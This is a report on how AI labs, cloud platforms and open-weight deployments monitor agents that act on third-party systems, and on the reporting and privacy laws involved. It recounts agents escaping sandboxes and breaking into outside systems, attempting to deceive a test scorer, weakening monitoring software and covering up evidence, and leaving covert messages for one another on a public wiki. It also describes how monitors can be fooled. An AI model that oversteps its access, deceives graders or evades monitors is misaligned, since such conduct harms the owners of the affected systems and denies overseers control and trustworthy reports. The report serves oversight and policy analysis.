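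Anthropic also searched recent transcripts of its own evaluations of unreleased models. It found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, but no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's own sandboxes, but the search would not have covered the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July, which happened in an outside evaluator's environment.

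Anthropic mostly describes monitoring external deployments for misuse. Its released models come with classifiers that block prohibited cyber work as it happens, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) organises its cases around the groups that abused Claude. The newer safeguards for large customers may also detect agents that exceed their instructions, but customers must opt in. The August post sets a higher standard for evaluators who test models with reduced cyber safeguards. These evaluators should continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, give the monitor a statement of what the model may access, and end any run that goes beyond it. Anthropic says these practices do not apply to customers of safeguarded models such as Fable 5.

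### Google, Meta and xAI

Google published a plan for its internal agents in June 2026. Under the plan, Google treats an agent as a company would treat an employee who might turn against it (Shah and Flynn, 2026, *Securing the future of AI agents*). Trusted AI systems review the agent's reasoning and actions, and can block a step that looks harmful. Google accepts a review afterwards for low-risk actions that staff can reverse, but wants to block the most dangerous actions, such as a major cyberattack, before they happen.

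This rule would leave many actions on third-party systems to delayed review. For example, an agent might use a stray key to download a supplier's confidential price list, which is far less serious than a major cyberattack but harder to reverse than some damage to Google's own systems. Google can restore a file that an agent deletes from those systems, but it cannot make the supplier's prices secret again.

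By June, Google had built a prototype that reviewed its coding agents' work asynchronously and sent suspicious cases to people. The prototype had analysed a million tasks. Most flagged events came from agents that misunderstood a request or tried too hard to satisfy it, much as OpenAI found with its own coding agents.

Google has also worked on permissions. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), John "Four" Flynn, who leads security at Google DeepMind, says it is not enough to give an agent the same access as the employee it works for. One agent may do several people's jobs, and it may be unclear whom it is working for. He would prefer access that changes with the task, so that an agent could open a database for one job and lose that access minutes later. This would limit what an agent can do inside Google, but it would help third parties only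 if the system also controlled outside connections and the use of credentials the agent found elsewhere.

Flynn said that much of the plan was already under way and some of it was in production, including work on access control and on monitoring models' reasoning. In July, Shah and Farquhar wrote that Google had built monitors into its internally deployed agents and was still improving their coverage. Google proposes to measure its monitoring by the share of traffic covered, the share of misbehaviour caught and the response time. These measures are sensible, but the June announcement gives no results for them, so outsiders cannot compare Google's coverage with the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

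The prototype also helped Google build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent. The monitor lets Google respond to problems such as accidental data deletion, and seems to be Google's closest equivalent to OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for GPT-6 Astra. However, deleting data mostly harms the user, and Google's announcement does not mention intrusions into other people's systems. Google also uses activation probes in its products to help defend against misuse.

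Meta's public commitments concern extreme risks. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic outcomes from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In July, its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated the model's loss-of-control capabilities as "moderate or lower".

A rating like this describes what a model could do and does not show whether anyone checks what the company's agents do. A model that is far from causing a catastrophe can still log in to a stranger's server. METR's general findings apply to Meta, which let METR study its internal agents. The monitors caught many problems, but they varied in quality and could be fooled. These findings do not show how Meta's monitoring compared with that of the other three, or whether Meta monitors customers' agents for misalignment.

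xAI was not among the four companies in METR's assessment, so the assessment provides no evidence about how xAI monitors its agents in either setting.

### Models sold through cloud platforms

When a customer uses a lab's model through a cloud platform, the platform may do the monitoring instead of the lab. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS runs the abuse detection, looking for activity that breaks its own terms or those of the model's developer. In its early November documentation, AWS sets different rules for different models.

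| Model on Amazon Bedrock | What AWS keeps for abuse detection |
|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models | Traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days; AWS staff may review what a classifier flags |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Nothing under zero data retention (ZDR), until the end of 2026 |
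| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | No special retention |

The developers receive none of the retained text and cannot enter the AWS-owned accounts where their models run. An older version of the abuse detection page said AWS might share classifier statistics with developers, but the November version omits this sentence. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic is due to receive alerts about suspicious cases, but not the conversations themselves.

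AWS also deals with the customer when its system detects a possible violation. It may email the address on the customer's account to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend access to a particular model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply. OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably have to ask AWS to act. This procedure suits a customer who keeps breaking the rules, but it is too slow to stop an agent that is currently inside someone's server, and it depends on the customer reading the email.

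The AWS page describes monitoring for misuse. It does not mention a check like OpenAI's for whether an agent has departed from its user's instructions, and an honest customer whose agent does so may not have broken any terms that AWS enforces.

Developers' access differs on other platforms. OpenAI cannot read the records on Azure, while Anthropic receives customers' data on Microsoft Foundry and, for its most capable models, on Google Cloud. A developer may therefore be able to investigate an agent on one platform but have no access to records of the same agent on another.

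This makes it harder to warn victims. Suppose the timber supplier works out that its intruder was a Claude agent and writes to Anthropic. If the furniture maker used Fable 5 on Bedrock, AWS may have the transcript, but Anthropic does not. The supplier has no contract with AWS and probably doesn't know that AWS is involved. Anthropic would have to pass the complaint to AWS without an account number, and AWS would have to search its records in time.

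An attacker who divided a campaign between Anthropic's API and two cloud platforms would be harder to trace, because each company would hold only part of the evidence. Banning the attacker from one service also would not automatically close the accounts on the others.

### Open-weight models

When someone runs a model's downloaded weights on their own computer, the developer receives no prompts, outputs or tool calls, so it cannot refuse the agent's requests. This applies to open-weight models from Mistral, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Developers that also sell access to such a model through their own API can monitor that traffic, but a customer who dislikes the monitoring can run the same model elsewhere.

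The developer of an open-weight model can prepare it before release and supply tools for others to use. It can train the model to refuse to carry out attacks and forbid them in the licence, but it cannot directly see whether users comply. OpenAI has released GPT OSS Safeguard, a pair of open models that check text against a policy the operator writes. An operator could use them as part of a monitor. Google has released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools mainly for researchers studying the internal workings of its open model Gemma 3.

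Tools like these help honest users much more than they help the victims of dishonest ones. A furniture maker that runs an open model has good reason to install a monitor that warns it when the agent strays. It would have an advantage over a customer of a closed model, because it can read the model's full reasoning and could build its own activation probes. Someone who wants the agent to break into other people's systems won't install the monitor. Users of open-weight models can therefore monitor for misalignment if they care to, but it falls to other parties to monitor for misuse.

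Several of those parties can still observe part of the agent's work:

- **A company that hosts the model** and sells access to it is in the same position as a lab with an API. It can read the text that goes in and out, and it can close the account.
- **A company that only rents out the computer** does not normally read the conversation, but it may have records of the connections the computer made. It can switch the computer off.
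- **The user's employer** may have both the transcript and the network log if the agent runs on its equipment.
- **The owner of the affected system** can see the intruder's requests and internet address, and can block them.

If a private person runs the agent at home, the first three may all be missing. The owner of the targeted system then has to notice the intrusion without help, as Hugging Face did in July using its own AI. Most website owners, including the timber supplier, have nothing comparable.

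### Cannot, agreed not to, or has not chosen to

A developer may not monitor an agent's work because it cannot examine the work, has agreed not to, or has not chosen to. These cases look the same to the victim, since nobody at the lab noticed in any of them, but they differ in who could change the situation.

| Unmonitored work | Reason | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded model on a private computer | The developer cannot | Nobody, for weights already released |
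| Network connections from an API customer's machine | The developer cannot, without the customer's logs | The customer |
| OpenAI's models on Amazon Bedrock | The developer has left monitoring to AWS | OpenAI and AWS |
| Past conversations under zero data retention (ZDR) | The developer has agreed not to keep them | The developer and the customer |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests in July | The developer had not chosen to | OpenAI |
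| Most of Anthropic's less common internal tool use, before August | The developer had not chosen to | Anthropic |

The boundaries are somewhat blurred. A developer cannot monitor a downloaded model, but it chose to publish the weights and could have offered the model only through an API. Anthropic could have read far more than 0.2% of its other tool-using traffic, but reading everything would have cost more and produced more false alarms for a team that examines about 50 cases a week. In August, after the incidents, it extended monitoring to most internal agent use within weeks, which suggests that cost had not been an absolute barrier.

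Privacy can reasonably explain gaps in monitoring customers, but it explains little about gaps in monitoring a lab's own tests, where the lab owns the computers and the records. Outsiders can usually learn what a lab has agreed not to read from a customer agreement or a platform's documentation, and anyone can see that a model is available to download. They normally can't see gaps in internal monitoring unless the lab publishes its sampling rates, as Anthropic did, or lets an outside group such as METR measure the gaps.

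## What the law requires and what it restricts

A lab that learns one of its agents has entered a third party's computer may have to report this to a government, but it may also have promised a customer to keep it confidential. As of December 2026, frontier developers have reporting duties in the EU and California, and similar duties begin in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote the American state laws mainly with disasters in mind, so those laws don't cover most of the intrusions described so far.

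### What counts as a reportable incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
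- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's *S. 8828*, which contains the current RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definitions.

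This list does not include breaking into a third party's computer, since the only unauthorised access it includes is access to the lab's own model. A cyberattack by an agent could qualify as a catastrophe only if it did enormous damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and presumably cost far less than $1 billion, so it could qualify only under the fourth heading. The agents tried to deceive the test's scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is a control and whether the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk. An agent quietly using a timber supplier's key would clearly not qualify.

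New York's original definition was broader. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and signed an amendment replacing it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

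The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. Its definition includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is one of these rights, so an agent that copied patients' records could cause a reportable incident even if nobody was physically hurt, though one that copied a price list probably would not.

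### Deadlines, and when they start

| Law | In force | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Must the developer look for incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, for risks on a large scale |
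| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only as its own published framework provides |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only as its own published framework provides |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | From 2028, as its own published framework provides |

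In all three states, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

What starts a deadline can matter as much as its length. California's deadline runs from discovery, which might give a developer time to investigate before it concludes that it has discovered anything. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois law start the clock as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief.

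Even the longer deadline could be hard to meet. OpenAI took about four weeks after finding the Medicare portal intrusion to send its first notice. If California had treated the intrusion as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state within 15 days.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU's code requires companies to report the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events and the root cause of a serious incident, among other details. After the first report, they must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

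### A duty to look?

The EU comes closest to requiring a lab to search for incidents. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, companies must keep monitoring a model after they release it. They must also follow outside sources, such as media reports and incident databases, and give users and third parties a way to report incidents. The code requires companies to start keeping track of relevant information before they learn of an incident, because by then evidence "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented."

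This favours keeping some records, but it does not require companies to read every customer's transcripts. The code covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and it lets companies choose among several monitoring methods. It is also voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act, however, is binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

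The American laws enforce each lab's own promises. California requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover risks from internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a lab's promise to monitor all its internal agents, but it has less to enforce if the promise is vaguer.

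From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to examine each large developer's compliance and internal controls every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party*. An auditor could find that a lab's monitors do not cover the work its framework describes. But the audit tests compliance with the Illinois law, which does not require the framework to mention small intrusions into other people's systems.

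These state laws may not last in their present form. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### What privacy law allows

Privacy law generally allows monitoring, with conditions that become harder to meet as a lab moves from scanning text to storing it and letting people read it.

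Even a brief automated scan needs a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the text contains personal data. A lab can usually argue that it has a legitimate interest in security, provided that the scan is necessary and does not override people's rights. On the API, however, the lab is often the customer's data processor and may use the data only on the customer's instructions. If it monitors for its own purposes, it becomes legally responsible for that use and needs its own justification. If an agent opens patient records, the transcript will contain health data, which the lab has the least freedom to keep because it requires an additional, narrower justification.

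Whether intercepting a message is legal in the United States depends mostly on consent. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting a message in transit unless one party to it consents. A lab that receives a prompt addressed to its own model is arguably a party, and the customer can also consent through the lab's terms. California's stricter law often requires everyone's consent, and an agent may handle messages from people who have never heard of the lab. In 2025 a federal judge in California let a claim go forward against Google over AI software that processed calls to other companies' customer service lines. The judge considered it relevant that Google could use the calls for its own purposes. A court might apply similar reasoning to a lab's monitoring.

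The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. A lab may keep personal data only as long as its stated purpose requires, and it must be able to justify the period it chooses. Thirty days seems defensible for detecting abuse. Keeping flagged records for longer is easier to justify than keeping everything just in case. The lab also cannot freely reuse records kept for safety for other purposes, such as training a model.

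Confidentiality contracts can be stricter than any of these laws. If a customer has promised its clients that no outsider will read their documents, the lab's staff cannot review them without breaking that promise, though the automated scans that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer may still be allowed. Confidentiality clauses commonly make an exception for disclosures that the law requires. Gaps in the reporting laws therefore matter more, because a lab that warns a victim voluntarily may not be covered by that exception.

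When a lab monitors its internal agents, it also monitors the employees who use them. European law allows this if the employer has a good reason, limits the intrusion and warns staff in advance. In 2017, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian worker whose employer had read his messages, partly because Romania's courts had not checked whether the employer had warned him beforehand. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, also has a say in introducing technology that can monitor them. A lab can probably meet these conditions if it tells employees what its monitors read and does not use the results to judge their performance.

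Network logs on a customer's machine are the hardest to obtain. EU rules generally require consent before anyone retrieves information from a user's device, unless the retrieval is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested, so a lab would usually have to ask the customer to share the logs.

### Who is responsible for the agent's break-in

The main American computer-access statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. In 2021 the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. On that approach, an agent that reads a public web page probably hasn't broken the Act, even if the owner dislikes it. An agent that logs in with a stranger's password has probably accessed the computer without authorisation, even if the password was publicly visible.

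But the Act punishes a person who intends the access, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The furniture maker wanted a list of prices and did not know about the key, and the lab did not know about the request. Perhaps neither committed an offence, although a person who deliberately did what the agent did might have.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in August that the Act and similar state laws "may be relevant" to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The firm thought it mattered whether an agent understood that it was acting on a real system, because this could affect what investigators think the company should have foreseen. But it thought the answer would not settle the legal question of intent.

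Breach of contract may be easier to prove. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, an agent created fake GitHub accounts to make its code appear to have support, and sent messages to real people. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access, so the breach did not result from a sandbox escape.

A victim could also sue for negligence, which does not require intent. The victim would have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions. This becomes easier as incidents accumulate. Before May 2026, a lab could perhaps have said that it did not expect an agent with a spreadsheet task to attack the software around it, but that would be hard to argue now. California has also barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

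It is unclear how a court would divide responsibility between a lab and its customer. In training, testing and internal deployment, the lab made the model and chose the task, so there is usually nobody else to share the blame except an outside evaluator. In external deployment, the customer wrote the instructions and often ran the tools, while the lab trained the model to be persistent. New York's law expressly lets a large developer argue that someone else is responsible. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may provide some early answers, but it concerns OpenAI's own research agents, so it might do little to clarify customers' responsibility.

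### Is a lab safer not knowing?

A cynic could argue from these rules that a lab is better off not monitoring its agents, because it then has less to report and a plaintiff has less evidence to find. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave this as a reason for the gaps described earlier. OpenAI said it had prioritized its riskiest work, and both companies cited privacy for the gaps in monitoring customers' work. The argument is still worth testing because it could influence a company's lawyers even if nobody states it.

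Anthropic's experience gives this some support. It found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure in July. According to Lowenstein Sandler, none of the three organisations had noticed. If Anthropic had not looked, it would probably have had no victims to notify on 27 July and nothing to disclose three days later. The state laws could also reward not looking, because their deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred.

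New York has also accepted that a developer's knowledge can be limited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Hochul's statement that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated party. That is reasonable for open-weight models, but it does not excuse a lab that could examine its own test runs and chooses not to.

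*SB3444*, a bill proposed in the Illinois General Assembly, would give AI developers more reason to avoid learning how their agents misbehave. A developer that met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually involves ignoring a risk one knows about, so a developer that had studied its agents' misbehaviour could find it harder to claim this protection.

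For serious incidents, though, ignorance is a poor defence. In the EU, failing to track them can itself breach the law. American courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. In negligence cases, courts consider what a company should have known. A lab also cannot choose ignorance once its staff have seen the warning signs, as OpenAI's responders did on 27 June.

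A lab that does not know what its agents did also faces a practical risk, because other parties may hold some of the evidence. Hugging Face, for example, found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. A lab without records could not show that its agent took one file rather than a thousand, or that the customer had told the agent to break in.

The argument is therefore strongest for small intrusions by customers' agents in the United States. The reporting laws do not cover these intrusions, the victims rarely notice them, and the lab has no clear duty to look for them. Flagging one brings the lab little legal benefit and may leave it with an awkward decision about whom to tell.

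### The hospital's portal

Suppose that in December 2026 a laundry company in California asks an agent to find out when a private hospital will pay an overdue invoice. The agent runs on a frontier lab's API. It cannot find the invoice in the hospital's supplier portal, so it logs in with a clerk's password it found in a public document and downloads a payment file. The file also lists refunds to 600 patients and the treatments they had paid for. The agent reports that the hospital will pay on Friday.

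The lab does not have to report the incident under SB 53, because nobody was hurt, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent did not deceive the lab. The New York and Illinois laws will not change this in January. Even if the incident were reportable, the lab would have to tell the state, not the hospital, and California exempts such reports from its public records law.

The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and loss of control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. Read literally, the rule would not cover an agent that had changed doses in patients' medication records if no patient had yet taken a changed dose.

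The laundry company probably has no duty to tell the hospital either. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers healthcare providers, insurers and contractors that handle patient information for them, but a company that only washes a hospital's sheets is not such a contractor. California's data breach law applies mainly to businesses whose own systems were broken into. The laundry company's contract with the hospital might require it to report security problems. Even if it doesn't, a lawyer might advise the company to report this one, since it now holds 600 patients' private information.

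The answer changes if the customer is the hospital's billing contractor, because HIPAA would then generally require the contractor to notify the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The deadline runs from the day the contractor would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, so ignoring the lab's alerts would not postpone it. This rule is much better for victims than the one in the frontier AI laws.

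If the hospital were in the EU, the lab might have to report the incident to the AI Office as a breach of data protection rights. The code would require the report to describe the affected parties, so the AI Office could learn which hospital was involved and warn it. The lab would still be required to inform only the authorities, not the hospital.

The lab could also warn the hospital, as OpenAI did with organisations affected by its research agents. If the agent belonged to a customer, the lab would first have to check its confidentiality terms and the federal Stored Communications Act, which limits when some providers can disclose the contents of customers' communications. It is unclear whether the Act covers an AI lab in this role. A lab could remove much of the doubt by having customers agree in advance that it may warn the owner of any system their agent enters.

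Once the hospital knows what happened, HIPAA would ordinarily require it to notify the patients and the federal government within 60 days, and the local media too if more than 500 of the patients live in the state. But the portal's log shows only that a clerk signed in with the right password, so the hospital may never have a reason to investigate.

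## What monitoring for actions on third-party systems would take

The hospital in the last example would learn of the break-in only if someone else noticed it and told the hospital. Doing that reliably requires eight things. Labs have parts of most of them, generally better developed for their own research than for customers' agents.

| Requirement | In the lab's own research and staff use | In customers' use |
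|---|---|---|
| A statement of what the agent may do | The lab sets the task and can write the rules | The customer's instructions, often vague |
| Records the agent cannot edit | The lab holds them, but agents have weakened some monitoring software | The lab keeps some for a limited time; the customer may keep others |
| A link between transcripts and network logs | OpenAI compares them for sensitive work | Possible for hosted tools; otherwise the customer must share its logs |
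| A way to connect sessions and agents | OpenAI gives each research job an ID | New systems at OpenAI and Anthropic compare stored requests |
| Detectors | Several layers at OpenAI; heavy sampling in places at Anthropic | OpenAI's monitor for Astra; mainly misuse classifiers elsewhere |
| The power to stop the agent in time | OpenAI can halt a research job within 35 seconds of an order | OpenAI can refuse the next request in some API formats |
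| Review that respects privacy | Staff read flagged work | Customers review flagged records under the newest designs |
| A route for telling the affected party | OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations | Anthropic has warned victims of misuse; OpenAI's guides describe no procedure |

Two papers proposed much of this before agents were in wide use. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggested seven practices, including limits on what an agent may do, automatic monitoring and a dependable way to switch the agent off. In 2024, Chan proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Shavit and colleagues list open questions for every practice, and Chan wants more research on the measures and their drawbacks before anyone adopts them.

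### A statement of what the agent may do

"A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express. He expects companies to keep buying monitoring dashboards without writing down the boundary, so the dashboards will compare agents with a vague idea of good behaviour.

For third-party systems, the statement has to protect an owner who had no part in writing it. The furniture maker could tell its agent that it may read public pages, may log in only with credentials the company has given it, may not post or run commands on anyone else's server, and must ask for instructions if a site refuses access. A monitor can check most of these rules without knowing the timber supplier's terms. For example, the credentials rule forbids using the stray key whether or not the supplier would have minded.

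Most customers won't write such rules, so the defaults matter. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving agents common-sense defaults, such as assuming that users don't want their money spent and choosing the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. A developer could also have agents assume that a credential the user did not supply belongs to someone else. This would occasionally annoy a user with a good reason to use a published trial key, but that user could tell the agent the key is fine to use.

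Many website owners use a robots.txt file to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, and the file does not cover what a visitor may do after opening a page, such as logging in or posting a comment.

A statement can also go out of date, because an agent approved to look up information may later be able to change it. Arora warns that an agent may gradually gain tools and access until it does far more than anyone approved, without any single moment that looks like an incident. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that the share of tools used by agents that act directly rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These tools can, for example, edit files, run code or make payments.

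### Records the agent cannot edit

METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat observability tools, the software that records and displays what a system is doing, as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This would presumably mean sending the records to a separate machine that the agent cannot access, and reviewing changes to the logging software as carefully as changes to the login system.

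Jenkins and colleagues list cryptographic integrity checks among the promising methods. In a common version, each log entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and anyone with a safe copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. However, this protects only what the log already contains. If an agent gives a false account of its work, the check will not detect it.

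A common objection to keeping good records is that they cost too much. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, and argue that logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would be impractical. This is a fair objection to logging everything, but a much weaker one to keeping what Shavit and colleagues call a ledger of actions, a plain list of what the agent did.

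Suppose a lab's customers run 10 million agent sessions a day, each with 50 actions. For each action, the ledger records the time, the address the agent contacted, the type of action, the amount of data, and a fingerprint of any credential it used. At 500 bytes per action, the ledger would grow by 250 gigabytes a day, or about 91 terabytes a year. OpenAI is searching more than 500 times that much data in its old research records.

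Such a ledger could be kept for a year even if the transcripts expired after 30 days, so a supplier that checks its logs once a quarter could still compare them with it. Chan also gives a reason to keep logs after an agent stops running: a user may start a new agent to continue its work. But even a list of addresses can reveal a company's plans or a person's illness, so the ledger would need its own privacy rules.

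### A link between transcripts and network logs

A ledger based only on tool calls would miss whatever a script did after the agent started it. Network logs can fill that gap if someone can match them to the transcript. Matching by time works when one agent has a machine to itself, but becomes guesswork when dozens share it. It would be better to number each tool call and attach that number to every connection that opens while the call runs. A reviewer could then see, for example, that tool call 31, which the agent described as one request, had contacted the supplier 400 times.

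OpenAI makes this comparison for sensitive internal work, as Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) also notes. A lab could do the same for customers whenever it hosts the browser or code runner. On the API, customers run most tools themselves, so the records are held by parties who, as Srikumar and Nguyen observe, do not share them.

Customers could close part of the gap by having their software return a short network summary with each tool result. Few would do this unprompted, and the lab would have to trust a report from the machine the agent had been working on. Because most web traffic is encrypted, the summary would also typically show only which servers the machine contacted and how much data moved, not what it sent, such as a password.

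### A way to connect sessions and agents

Shavit and colleagues propose giving each agent a unique identifier, like a business registration, that traces back to the person or company responsible for the agent. Chan develops the idea and sets out three choices for the designer: which of an agent's outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. A request to a website could carry the identifier in its header, the technical information sent with every request.

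An identifier can also lead to what Chan calls an agent card, which might describe the underlying model and its test results, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. If the timber supplier's log contained an identifier, the supplier could give it to the lab without knowing the furniture maker's name. Chan describes a regulator using an identifier in much the same way after complaints about a scam, then asking the company that runs the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

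Anyone can copy a plain line of text, so Shavit and colleagues expect bad actors to forge identifiers. Digital signatures make forgery much harder. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published one for signing web requests. OpenAI adopted it for ChatGPT agent, a browsing agent launched in July 2025, so that websites could confirm that a visit came from OpenAI. Websites can use such a signature to check whose agent is visiting, but not whether the agent has permission for what it does next.

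A lab can easily attach identifiers when it hosts the browser, but a script on a customer's machine can send requests without one. Shavit and colleagues also acknowledge that some victims never get the chance to ask for an identifier, for instance when an agent has only helped a hacker prepare an attack. Identifiers therefore seem most useful for ordinary agents that misbehave while working for honest customers. Such cases make up much of the misalignment problem but relatively little of the misuse problem.

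Inside the lab, identifiers could reveal conduct that looks harmless in any one session. Shavit and colleagues asked in 2023 how a monitor might notice an agent storing information on the internet to retrieve in a later session. OpenAI's agents did something similar in 2026 when they left messages for one another on DseWiki. One session that posts to an old programming wiki is unremarkable, but 300 sessions from the same test contacting that wiki in a day would stand out in the ledger, even if nobody read the agents' text.

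Monitoring is harder when agents start other agents. Chan wrote in 2024 that there was no way to tell when an agent had created a sub-agent. A lab can avoid much of this problem on its own machines by refusing to run any sub-agent that does not carry its parent's identifier, but it cannot enforce this when the sub-agent runs on another company's model. Arora says there are not yet good tools for monitoring interactions between two organisations' agents, because each organisation sees only its own half.

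### Detectors that do not overwhelm the reviewers

Labs already have classifiers, activation probes and models that review transcripts. But unauthorised actions by customers' agents are probably rare, and even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of the 10 million daily sessions include an improper action on a third-party system. A quick check catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. A slower check then examines every flagged session. It confirms 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones.

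| | 100 bad sessions a day | 10 bad sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| True cases after the quick check | 95 | 9.5 |
| False alarms after the quick check | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| True cases after the slower check | About 86 | About 9 |
| False alarms after the slower check | About 100 | About 100 |
| Share of final alerts that are true | 46% | 8% |

If each alert takes a person half an hour to review, the 10,095 alerts from the quick check would require about 630 people working eight-hour days. The slower check would require only 12 people, who would each find about one real case an hour. A large lab could afford that, but its reviewers would have to examine about 1,300 alerts a week, compared with the roughly 50 internal cases that Anthropic's researchers examine.

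If bad sessions are ten times rarer, the number of false alarms stays the same, because nearly all of them come from honest sessions. Reviewers would spend more than six hours on each real case they found, and 11 of every 12 alerts would be false. To get back to 46%, the slower check would have to become ten times better at clearing honest sessions. People who see mostly false alarms tend to stop looking closely. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout figure for staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day.

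The example may overstate the slower check's accuracy, because the honest sessions that reach it are the ones that already looked suspicious, such as authorised security tests and employees recovering lost passwords. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, it would raise 500 false alarms a day, and only about 15% of the alerts would be true, even with 100 bad sessions a day.

Commercial products use the same two-stage structure. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a system in which a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, sorts agents' tool calls by severity and a Claude model examines those above a threshold. The default version uses Claude Opus 4.7. A cheaper version sends fewer cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is slightly less accurate.

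Apollo Research tested the system on 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions, which it made by inserting failures of graded severity into real records. The accuracy figures cover only the mildest cases (1–3 on a 10-point scale) and the most severe (8–10), and an ordinary login with a stranger's key might well fall between them. A test this small also cannot establish the very low false-alarm rates that a large lab needs. At a rate of 0.1%, even 2,000 harmless tool calls would produce only about two false alarms, too few to measure the rate reliably.

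Clearer rules may improve monitoring as much as better models would. Chan expects real-time monitoring to work best for violations of clear rules, such as limits on an agent's tools and permissions. It is much easier to detect whether an agent used a credential that its user had not supplied than whether it behaved badly, and the more specific check should raise fewer false alarms.

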